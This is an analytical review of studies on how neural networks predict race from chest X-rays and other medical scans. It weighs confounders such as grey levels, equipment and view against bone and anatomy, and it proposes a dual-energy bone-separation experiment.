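The jump in the last row is more likely to come from pooling images from different sources than from the size of the dataset. Burns and colleagues emphasise the highest figure, 0.77, and say that performance generally rose with dataset size, but the Boston set, by far the largest single source, had almost the lowest AUCs. Boston supplied 45% of the Black patients' images and 72% of the other patients' images, so a model that recognised Boston images from their grey levels would reach an AUC of 0.63 without any information about the patients.

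The decision-tree program's AUC of 0.77 may also be a mistake. The paper reports it with an accuracy of 68.5%, but only a quarter of the images came from Black patients, so answering "not Black" every time would be right 75% of the time. The neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684 on the same images, so the paper may have swapped the decision-tree program's two figures. If so, the program's AUC was 0.69.

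Grey levels still contain some information about race within a single source. Some of it could come from age, since the Black patients in Minnesota averaged 47 years and the White patients 61. A program that predicted race from exact age alone would reach an AUC of about 0.70. However, Burns and colleagues could not predict age from grey levels in the Emory images. They also tested the neural network on 5,718 Emory images from male inpatients aged 60–80, and it still reached an AUC of 0.67–0.69.

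This result is consistent with the AUC of 0.50 that Gichoya and colleagues got from the average brightness of tissues, because two images can have the same average brightness but very different numbers of dark, medium and bright pixels.

### Fewer pixels in the range that includes bone

On average, Black patients' images had more pixels than other patients' between grey levels 10 and 65, and fewer between 170 and 190. Burns and colleagues associate the darker range with background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs, and the brighter range with bone and some organs. Because Black Americans have higher bone density on average, one might have expected their images to have more bright pixels.

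The rescaling makes this hard to interpret. Suppose part of a rib has a value of 2,200 before conversion and the brightest pixel in the image, in the spine, has a value of 3,000. The rib becomes 187 on the new scale, within the 170–190 range. If the spine were 10% brighter, the same part of the rib would become 170, at the bottom of the range, and slightly darker parts of the rib would fall below it. A metal implant with a value of 3,600 would lower the first part to 156. Denser bone in one part of the image can therefore reduce the number of bone pixels counted in this range.

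Using percentages causes a second problem, because a slim patient leaves more empty background around the body. If the dark pixels rise from 20% to 25% of an image, the rest falls from 80% to 75%, so the share at a typical brighter level drops by about 6% even if the bones are the same. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their counts still contain information about body build. They also got similar AUCs (0.62–0.65, for Black versus White patients) in underweight, normal, overweight and obese patients, so weight for height can't be the whole explanation, but weight for height misses many differences in build.

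The lower count between 170 and 190 is therefore not evidence that Black patients' bones are less dense, and it does not show that a network recognises race from bone.

### One machine model at a fixed voltage

If differences between machines or settings revealed race, holding them constant should lower the AUC. Burns and colleagues tested this with Emory images from one machine model, the Carestream DRX-Revolution. They also restricted the images to a single tube voltage, to exposures of 1–4 milliampere-seconds (a measure of how much radiation the tube emits), or to both. They trained one network on grey-level counts and another on the full images. The AUCs are for distinguishing Black from White patients.

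| Images from one machine model | Grey-level counts | Full images |
|---|---|---|
| No further restriction | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Same voltage | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Exposure of 1–4 milliampere-seconds | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The full-image result is strong evidence against differences in machine model or voltage as the main source. It also makes the view an unlikely explanation, because this machine is a mobile unit used mostly at the bedside, where nearly all X-rays are AP views. The evidence on exposure is weaker, because the permitted exposures span a fourfold range.

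The differences among the grey-level results are less trustworthy because the team trained each of these networks only once. With both restrictions, the network trained to distinguish Black patients from all others had an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing and suggests that its training went wrong.

The same full-image method identified sex with an AUC of 0.99 but placed only 47–49% of patients in the correct body mass index category. This makes it less likely that the race network worked mainly by recognising obesity, although the category boundaries are arbitrary and people near them are easy to misclassify.

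Some technical differences could remain even with one model of machine. Two Emory hospitals might use different processing presets or crop their images differently, and one might treat more Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training networks on images from a single type of equipment and from a single hospital location, and prediction of race remained accurate. Accuracy fell on CheXphoto, a set of re-photographed Stanford X-rays, but was still better than chance. Re-photographing changes grey levels, sharpness and sometimes the angle, so the drop doesn't show which of these mattered.

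### Equalising brightness and distorting shape

*Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that networks can identify race without the grey-level counts. Before training, the team applied histogram equalisation to all 194,359 of their Boston X-rays. This method ranks an image's pixels from darkest to brightest and spreads them as evenly as possible over the grey scale. Every image then has nearly the same share of pixels at each level, which removes most of the information that Burns's team used. A network trained on the equalised images still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95.

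Wang and colleagues then used software to distort the geometry of the images, rotating each one by up to 90°, slanting it by up to 45°, shrinking it to as little as 40% of its size and bending it as a fisheye lens would. They trained and tested a new network on the distorted images.

| What the network identified | AUC, undistorted | AUC, distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.954 | 0.826 |
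| White patients | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Asian patients | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Patients aged 60–80 | 0.795 | 0.581 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

The AUC for Black patients fell substantially, equivalent to a drop in D from 2.4 to 1.3, while the AUC for sex barely changed. This suggests that race prediction relies more than sex prediction on precise shapes and proportions. Slanting a picture changes rib angles and the ratio of the chest's width to its height, but a network can still recognise breast tissue.

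Loss of detail probably explains only part of the fall. The images were 224 pixels wide, so shrinking them to 40% leaves about 90 pixels. In the original team's resolution test, the networks still reached 0.92 at 80 pixels. The distorted images may also be harder to learn from, and training lasted at most 15 passes through the data. The shapes that matter could be those of the skeleton, the outline of the body or the patient's posture.

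Wang and colleagues intended the distortions to make disease detection fairer. Training on distorted images reduced the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 5.5 percentage points to 5.2, a relative reduction of 5.45%. The margin of error around each figure was about 4.5 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* tested a form of equalisation that adjusts contrast separately in small tiles of the image. The table gives AUCs for predicting race. The networks had first learned to detect disease in Boston images, and only their last layer was then retrained to predict race, as in the experiments by Glocker and colleagues.

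| Treatment of the images | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 |
| Local equalisation | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 |
| Masking everything except the lungs and a margin | 0.630 | 0.566 |

Evening out the contrast made no difference. Cropping and masking lowered the AUC at Stanford but hardly changed it in Boston, which suggests that some of the information that transfers between hospitals lies outside the lungs, in the shoulders, arms, neck or background. As in other tests that retrain only the last layer, the AUCs are low and don't show how well a network fully trained to predict race would do on the same images.

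### How much of the signal these factors can carry

Adding the squared separations (D²) of the measured factors gives a rough estimate of how far they fall short. The table uses the highest published AUC for grey levels, which is a generous choice. The 15-percentage-point difference between Black and White patients in the share of AP views is an assumption made for illustration. The age and sex figures come from the Boston patients in Burns's study, where the Black patients averaged 54.5 years and 63% were women, while the White patients averaged 62.5 years and 50% were women.

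| Cue | AUC alone | D² |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-level counts | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| Age and sex, if a network reads both perfectly | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| View, if the AP share differs by 15 points | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| All of these, if independent | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| Needed for an AUC of 0.97 | 0.97 | 7.08 |

Together these cues supply about a fifth of the required D². Removing them would lower the AUC only from 0.97 to 0.95. The calculation leaves out technical differences that nobody has measured, such as cropping, positioning and sharpening by each manufacturer's software. A network might get more information about race from these than from the grey levels. But they could explain the results at other hospitals only if they correlated with race in much the same way in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta.

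Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on heart ultrasound videos from 99,909 Stanford patients. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.74 at Stanford and 0.71 at a Los Angeles hospital, while the chest X-ray network trained at Stanford had reached 0.98. The ultrasound network recognised sex with an AUC of 0.93, so it would probably have predicted race better if differences in age, sex and disease were enough for near-perfect prediction. The comparison is imperfect because the two collections contain different patients, and ultrasound has no equivalent of the AP and PA views.

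Duffy and colleagues also showed that a biased dataset can make a model appear to recognise race. They selected training data with increasing imbalances between the groups, either in age or in sex, with White patients more likely to be men and other patients more likely to be women. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the imbalance. Real imbalances are usually much smaller. In their Los Angeles data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, and balancing the sexes lowered the AUC for identifying White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57.

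### Exposure set by race, and skin pigment

American X-ray technicians once used higher exposure settings for Black patients. In *Race Correction and the X-Ray Machine*, Bavli and Jones (2022) trace the practice to beliefs that Black people had denser bones, harder flesh or thicker skin. A 1960 textbook recommended 40–60% more exposure for Black patients, and General Electric's guides also advised an increase. In a 1968 survey in the San Francisco Bay Area, 75 of 90 technicians said they habitually raised the dose. After Senate hearings that year, federal health officials concluded that the practice had no scientific basis and advised against it, but nobody knows how long it lasted.

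If some technicians still did this, it could leave a trace in the images. Rescaling would remove the change in overall brightness, but 50% more exposure would also reduce random noise relative to the signal by about 18%, which a network might detect. A higher voltage would leave a clearer trace by changing the contrast between bone and soft tissue. There is no evidence that technicians set exposure by race in the collections used to train the networks, and fixing the voltage did not lower the AUC at Emory.

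The idea that skin colour itself affects X-rays is almost as old as the technology. Bavli and Jones quote a physician who claimed in 1896 that black skin would resist the rays. According to DOTmed, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the original race-prediction study, suggested in 2022 that X-ray and CT scanners might register melanin, the pigment in skin. Biometric Update's *Researchers question how AI system can determine race from X rays* describes this as speculation.

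Melanin is very unlikely to affect the grey levels of a radiograph, because it consists mostly of light atoms. In *Physico-Chemical Evaluation of Rationally Designed Melanins as Novel Nature-Inspired Radioprotectors*, Schweitzer, Howell and colleagues (2009) made several melanins and calculated their effective atomic number, an average that gives extra weight to heavier atoms. It was 6.4–7.1 for melanins without sulphur, which resemble the brown-black pigment of dark skin, compared with about 7.4 for water and about 13 for bone. Melanins with sulphur, which resemble the pigment of red hair, had values of 8.7–10.3.

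Skin also contains very little melanin. The pigment lies in the outer layer of the skin, which is about 0.1 mm thick over most of the body, and the beam crosses this layer twice. An extreme case gives an upper limit:

1. Suppose that one patient's outer skin is pure melanin, another's contains none, and melanin attenuates X-rays twice as strongly as soft tissue.
2. Soft tissue has an attenuation coefficient of about 0.2 per centimetre, so melanin would add another 0.2 per centimetre.
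3. Over 0.02 cm, the total attenuation rises by 0.004, as much as 0.2 mm of extra muscle would add.
4. If the totals in a chest X-ray range from 1.0 to 3.0 and the software spreads them over 255 grey levels, the difference is half a grey level.

Even this tiny change would be nearly uniform across the chest, so rescaling would remove most of it.

Melanin protects some fungi from radiation, and Schweitzer and colleagues found that it also protected hamster cells. But they used only 20 micrograms per millilitre, far too little to block the beam. They propose that melanin instead slows and traps the electrons that X-rays knock loose, which would limit damage to cells but would not make the skin visible on a radiograph.

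## Tests of whether the networks use bone

Skin pigment can't explain how networks predict race, and the measured differences in how hospitals take X-rays explain only a small part of it. Much of the remaining signal probably comes from the patient's bone, soft tissue or both. To find out which, researchers can alter an X-ray and see how a trained network's prediction changes, which shows what that network uses. They can also remove part of the image and train a new network on what is left, which shows only how much information about race remains.

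### Generated images that change the prediction

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained a race classifier on Boston chest X-rays, which identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96. The team, mostly at Google, then looked for the features it responded to:

1. They trained a program to compress each X-ray into a list of numbers and rebuild it from the list. Training penalised the program if the copy looked different from the original or if the classifier's prediction changed. The program therefore had to reproduce whatever the classifier responded to, even if people couldn't see it.
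2. The program had 5,952 internal settings, each of which altered the picture in some way. The team discarded 2,048 that tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes.
3. They raised and lowered each remaining setting by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, and counted how often the predicted probability of Black race moved by more than 15 percentage points.
4. They kept the settings that did this often enough and in a consistent direction. Nine passed.
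5. A panel of seven, including one radiologist, reviewed three of the nine in detail. An expert had picked these three because the changes were clear, distinct from one another and realistic.

In one of the three settings, the ribs, shoulder blades, upper arm bones and thoracic vertebrae stood out more as the predicted probability of Black race rose. This is the most direct evidence so far that a race classifier responds to the appearance of bone in chest X-rays.

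The panel noted that denser bone would look like this, but could not tell whether any difference in density came from biology or from environmental exposures, nutrition or social conditions that the dataset did not record. They also warned that the method was not designed to establish causes. Bones also stand out more at a lower tube voltage, under a thinner layer of soft tissue or after stronger sharpening. The result doesn't conflict with the clipping test, because clipping leaves the contrast between rib and lung intact.

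It is also unclear how much this cue contributes. Two patients picked at random differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so a change of four is extreme. A cue that matters only at that extreme might add little on ordinary X-rays. Lang and colleagues did not report how well conspicuity alone predicts race. If conspicuity reflects only bone density, and density differs between groups about as much in the chest as at the hip, conspicuity alone would have an AUC of about 0.66.

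The search was also less likely to find differences in skeletal shape, because the discarded settings came from the generator's first two layers, which in programs of this type usually control the picture's overall layout. A setting that widened the rib cage could easily have been among those discarded.

The other two settings the panel reviewed lowered the collarbones relative to the tops of the lungs and shrank the upper lungs as the probability of Black race rose. The panel considered both likely to be confounders. Enlarged upper lungs are a sign of chronic lung disease, which doctors may screen for less often in Black patients. Collarbones look higher in AP views, which are common at the bedside. AP views made up 68.9% of Black patients' images and 75.9% of White patients' images, although the panel had expected them to be more common among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often.

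That difference of 7 percentage points is in the right direction to explain the collarbones, but it is small. It is less than half the 15 points assumed earlier to illustrate how much the view could contribute, and a network that recognised the view perfectly would get an AUC of only 0.535 from the view alone. Collarbone position could therefore also reflect posture or the shape of the chest.

Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs*, found changes in shape. They trained a generator on 164,548 frontal X-rays from Stanford without telling it the patients' race. They then found the direction in its internal settings that best separated two racial groups, and moved individual X-rays along it. Moving between White and Black patients changed the shape of the shoulder bone and right lung and made the lungs more opaque. Moving between Asian and White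 patients changed the shape and size of the whole chest. They checked the method on patients with enlarged hearts, and the heart grew as expected.

The shoulder result fits the experiment in which networks trained on the top third of the X-ray did best, but Liang and colleagues showed sample images and did not measure the changes. Their method also combines every average difference between the groups, including any due to age, sex or the X-ray view, into one direction. The method shows how the groups' images differ, but a race classifier might use only some of those differences.

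Other generators rely on an assumed causal diagram. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) both altered Boston X-rays to show how they might look if the patient's race, sex, age or disease were different. Their diagrams do not include the X-ray machine or the view as separate variables, so any difference in how hospitals image racial groups can look like an effect of race. The researchers also judge success partly by whether a classifier recognises the new race in the altered image, but a generator could pass this test by changing only the grey levels. The 2025 paper cautions that good scores do not imply causal validity.

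Researchers could use generators to better test whether the networks use bone. They could measure the ribs and collarbones before and after each change a generator makes to a radiograph, then reverse only the changes in bone and see whether the network's prediction reverts.

### Whether RadDiff could have found a difference in bone

*RadDiff* listed mostly medical devices and signs of disease when it compared X-rays classified as White and Asian. Bone was not on the list, but whether that means anything depends on how the system works. It takes 20 X-rays from each group, and a program writes a report on each. A language model uses the reports and a grid of the images to propose differences between the groups. Another program scores each proposal by how much better its wording matches one group's full set of X-rays than the other's. The system then repeats the process, zooming in on regions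 that seem relevant.

Twenty X-rays per group are too few to reveal a small difference. Even with exact measurements, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.6) would give an average z of 1.9, so a comparison would miss it about half the time. With a d of 0.1, the 20-image averages would differ in the wrong direction 38% of the time. The chance of detecting a difference may be somewhat better than this, because the team selected X-rays that the classifier was confident about, which would exaggerate whatever features it used, but the language model looks at the images without measuring them.

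Scoring is another obstacle. The scoring program was trained to match X-rays with radiology reports, so its score for a proposal such as "slightly steeper ribs" would probably be unreliable even if the proposal were true.

The team tested the system on 57 pairs of image sets with known differences. Its top-ranked description was right for 47% of all pairs and 23% of the 13 hardest. However, the team used radiology reports to help devise the pairs and to sort the images, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system finds differences that radiologists don't write down. A more relevant test would use two sets of X-rays that differ only in a known bone measurement.

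The comparison of White and Asian patients has other weaknesses. After three passes through 15,000 images, the classifier chose correctly among three groups only about 75% of the time. The original team's chest networks trained on far more images and may have learned cues that this one missed. *RadDiff* also describes the classifier's training data as unstratified, although its comparison of pneumonia patients was balanced for age and sex. Large hernias and overinflated lungs are more common in older people, so the White patients in the comparison may simply have been older.

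The system's failure to mention bone is therefore almost no evidence against bone as a cue.

### Locating the information

Different methods of making saliency maps can highlight different parts of the same image. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (Konate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods on a network that predicts race from chest X-rays. A good map should highlight a region that is enough for the network to predict race, and removing that region should make the prediction wrong. When the region was 30% of the image, only one method, RISE, passed both tests.

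RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records the network's prediction each time, as *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* explains. A pixel gets a high score if the network tends to predict the patient's race more confidently when that pixel is visible.

The other seven methods failed, which is a reason to distrust heatmaps that nobody has tested this way. Even an accurate map shows only where the information is. A highlighted shoulder contains the collarbone, muscle and fat, and the network could be using any of them. Konate and colleagues also warn that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, and that networks may sometimes use low-level features of the image.

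Konate and colleagues removed a larger area of the picture than Gichoya and colleagues did, and they gave the altered images to an already trained network instead of training a new one. Their result may therefore be compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that no single ninth of the picture is necessary.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* also tests which parts of the picture matter, by masking and cropping, but in networks trained to detect disease. The mask kept the lungs and a 60-pixel margin around them, which is about 2.3 cm if the 1,024-pixel-wide picture covers 40 cm. It therefore left the ribs that cross the lungs, parts of the collarbones and probably the edges of the spine. It removed the arms and much of the shoulders, both bone and soft tissue, so a lower AUC after masking doesn't show which of the two mattered.

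On Stanford X-rays, masking lowered the AUC for race by 0.057 and for disease by 0.046, so the masked networks may just have performed worse overall on images from another hospital. Cropping lowered the AUC for race by 0.030 but for disease by only 0.004, which is better evidence that the discarded area contained information about race in particular. Cropping to the lungs also makes everyone's lungs fill the picture, which hides differences in body size.

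### Mammograms and brain scans

If networks can predict race from images that show no bone, bone can't be the only possible source of the signal. Bone could still be one of the sources in a chest X-ray.

Mammograms show the breast and often some chest muscle. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* used images of 23,057 women from four hospital sites at Emory. In that study, a network distinguished Black from White women with an AUC of 0.951 and was right for 86.7% of them. Breast density explains little of this. The density grade alone gives an AUC of about 0.57, calculated from the share of Black and White women's examinations in each of the four standard grades. Gichoya and colleagues got a similar AUC, 0.54, from tissue density in their own Emory mammograms.

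Differences in equipment also probably don't explain most of the network's ability to predict race. All the machines came from one manufacturer, and 50% of Black women's examinations and 47% of White women's included a second type of image. But the team did not test race prediction at an outside hospital, so differences between the four sites could have helped the network. It is not known which features of the breast or the image the network used.

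Simpler methods have found a weaker signal of race in breast MRI. *An Investigation Into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* (2023) trained decision-tree programs to predict race from numerical features of the images, such as those of the whole breast or the tumour, using scans of 100 Black and 100 White patients. The programs were right for 63–66% of another 200 patients, with a margin of error of about 7 points on each figure.

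*Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* tried to separate anatomy from the effects of the scanner. The researchers used software to remove the skull from each scan and made two versions of what was left. One was an image that kept the brain's structure but evened out differences in contrast. The other was a list of 512 numbers describing the contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. They trained networks on the original scans and on each version.

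The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of Black and White participants classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Dataset | White/Black participants | Original scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | 926/167 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | 1,542/84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| HCP | 830/168 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All three | 3,298/419 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

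If the networks' scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, a balanced accuracy of 0.93 would correspond to an AUC of 0.98, and 0.68 to an AUC of 0.75. The results for single datasets are uncertain because they include few Black participants. A fifth of the Black participants in ADNI is 17 people, so one error among them would change the balanced accuracy by 3 percentage points.

Anatomy's advantage over contrast is clearer when networks are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Networks trained on anatomy had a balanced accuracy of 0.82–0.99, while those trained on contrast had 0.50–0.70 and were often no better than guessing.

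The separation of anatomy from contrast was imperfect. A simple program could still use the anatomy images to identify which of 15 groups of scanners and settings a scan came from, and it was right 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% by guessing. The contrast numbers also predicted the volume inside the skull, but the recorded settings alone predicted it almost as well. Much of that link therefore probably arose because sites differed in both the settings they used and the people they scanned.

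These scans also retain information about the shape of the skull, even though the skull itself was removed from the images. The brain nearly fills the skull, so its outline follows the inside of the braincase. The researchers rotated and shifted the scans to align them but did not stretch them, which preserved the brain's size and proportions. Populations differ in the length and breadth of the braincase, so the network could have used skull shape. The result is good evidence that anatomy can reveal race, but weaker evidence that soft tissue does so independently of the skeleton.

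### Knees and dry bones

Bone takes up much more of a knee X-ray than of a chest X-ray. Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, trained a network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45–79. It distinguished White from non-White participants with an AUC of 0.98, but only 0.79 on 150 X-rays from two other American centres.

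The AUC for sex also fell, from 0.99 to 0.91. Measured by D, the separation by race fell from 2.9 to 1.1 and the separation by sex from 3.3 to 1.9. The network therefore probably relied partly on race cues peculiar to the original study, such as differences between clinics. Performance may also have fallen because the team appears to have divided the 9,582 images, not the people, into training and test sets. If images of a person's two knees were in different sets, the network could have done well on the test set by recognising the person.

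The result on the outside X-rays is still clearly better than guessing. If a fifth of those X-rays came from non-White patients, as in the original study, the margin of error is about 0.10 either way. The D of 1.1 is close to the 1.24 from the outline of the upper thigh bone in the study of hip shape. Heatmaps highlighted the inner knuckle of the thigh bone and the area around the notch at the knee, where anthropologists had already reported differences in notch width and shelf angle. This suggests that the network may use bone, but Yi and colleagues do not report testing their heatmaps as Konate and colleagues did, and the X-rays also show muscle, fat and the outline of the leg.

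X-raying dry bones would remove that uncertainty. Oura, Junno and colleagues X-rayed knee bones from the Terry collection for *Deep learning in sex estimation from knee radiographs* (2023). They took 199 X-rays of 100 skeletons, 48 recorded as White and 52 as Black, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI knee model estimates sex using skeletons from the 1800s*. A network trained on 70% of the images identified sex correctly in 90.3% of the test images. The published percentages match 28 correct out of 31, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

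Researchers could use the same X-rays to train a network to predict race from bone alone. With a collection this small, the network could detect only strong cues, and differences in birth year or living conditions between the Black and White skeletons could produce false cues.

Some researchers have isolated the shape of the skull. In *ANINet*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish skulls from two populations in China, 95 Han and 110 Uyghur. They used depth images of 3D skull models, which record only the distance to the surface at each pixel, so the network could use shape but not soft tissue or bone density. *Estimation of ancestry from cranial measurements based on MDCT data* compared distances between points on Japanese and Western Australian skulls, measured on CT scans. These distances depend much less on a scanner's brightness settings than a whole image does.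 But chest X-rays don't show the face or braincase, so neither study can show what a network trained on chest X-rays uses.

### The missing experiment on chest X-rays

No published study appears to have tested race prediction on chest X-rays with only the bones or with the bones removed. Tools for removing bones from the images exist because bones can obscure lung disease. *Chest X-Ray Bone Suppression for Improving Classification of Tuberculosis-Consistent Findings* (2021) trained a network to subtract the bones and leave a soft-tissue image, which improved the detection of tuberculosis. *An Efficient and Robust Method for Chest X-Ray Rib Suppression* (2023) treats the ribs' shadows as noise and provides matching images with and without ribs.

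A dual-energy X-ray, like DXA, separates bone from soft tissue using physics rather than a network's prediction. The same method can also remove the bone. With the DXA coefficients given earlier, 3.05H − L cancels bone and leaves 0.28s, where s is the mass of soft tissue. Chest machines use different energies, so they would need different multipliers. *GAN-based disentanglement learning for chest X-ray rib suppression* (2021) notes that heartbeats and breathing cause errors in these images, and describes an alternative in which researchers extract the bones from a CT scan and project them into a flat picture.

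A good experiment could combine these methods:

1. Collect dual-energy chest X-rays from patients whose race is recorded, and make a bone image and a soft-tissue image of each patient.
2. Train separate networks on the ordinary, bone and soft-tissue images of the same patients, and test them at another hospital.
3. Increase the bone image by 10%, add it back to the soft tissue and give the result to the network trained on ordinary X-rays. This simulates denser bones of the same shape, so any change in the prediction shows how much that network uses density.
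4. Extract skeletons from CT scans, give all the bone the same density and project it into flat pictures. A network trained on these pictures could use the skeleton's geometry but not differences in its mineral density.

If ordinary images gave an AUC of 0.97 and soft tissue alone gave 0.90, the remaining accuracy would have to come from bone. Bone alone would need an AUC of about 0.92 if the two sources were independent. If bone and soft tissue each gave nearly 0.97, they would contain much of the same information, and researchers would need the third step, and a similar one that altered the shape of the bones, to find out which the original network used.

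They would also need to check that the bones were gone. Faint edges often remain after subtraction, and a network could use them to infer the slope and spacing of the ribs. One check is to train another network to estimate those measurements from the soft-tissue image. If it succeeds, the image still contains information about the skeleton. Some of this information would remain even after perfect subtraction, because the outline of the lungs follows the shape of the rib cage. An AUC from soft-tissue images could therefore overstate how much information is independent of bone.

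The fourth step may be the easiest to start with, because Gichoya and colleagues have already trained networks on chest CT scans of patients whose race was recorded.
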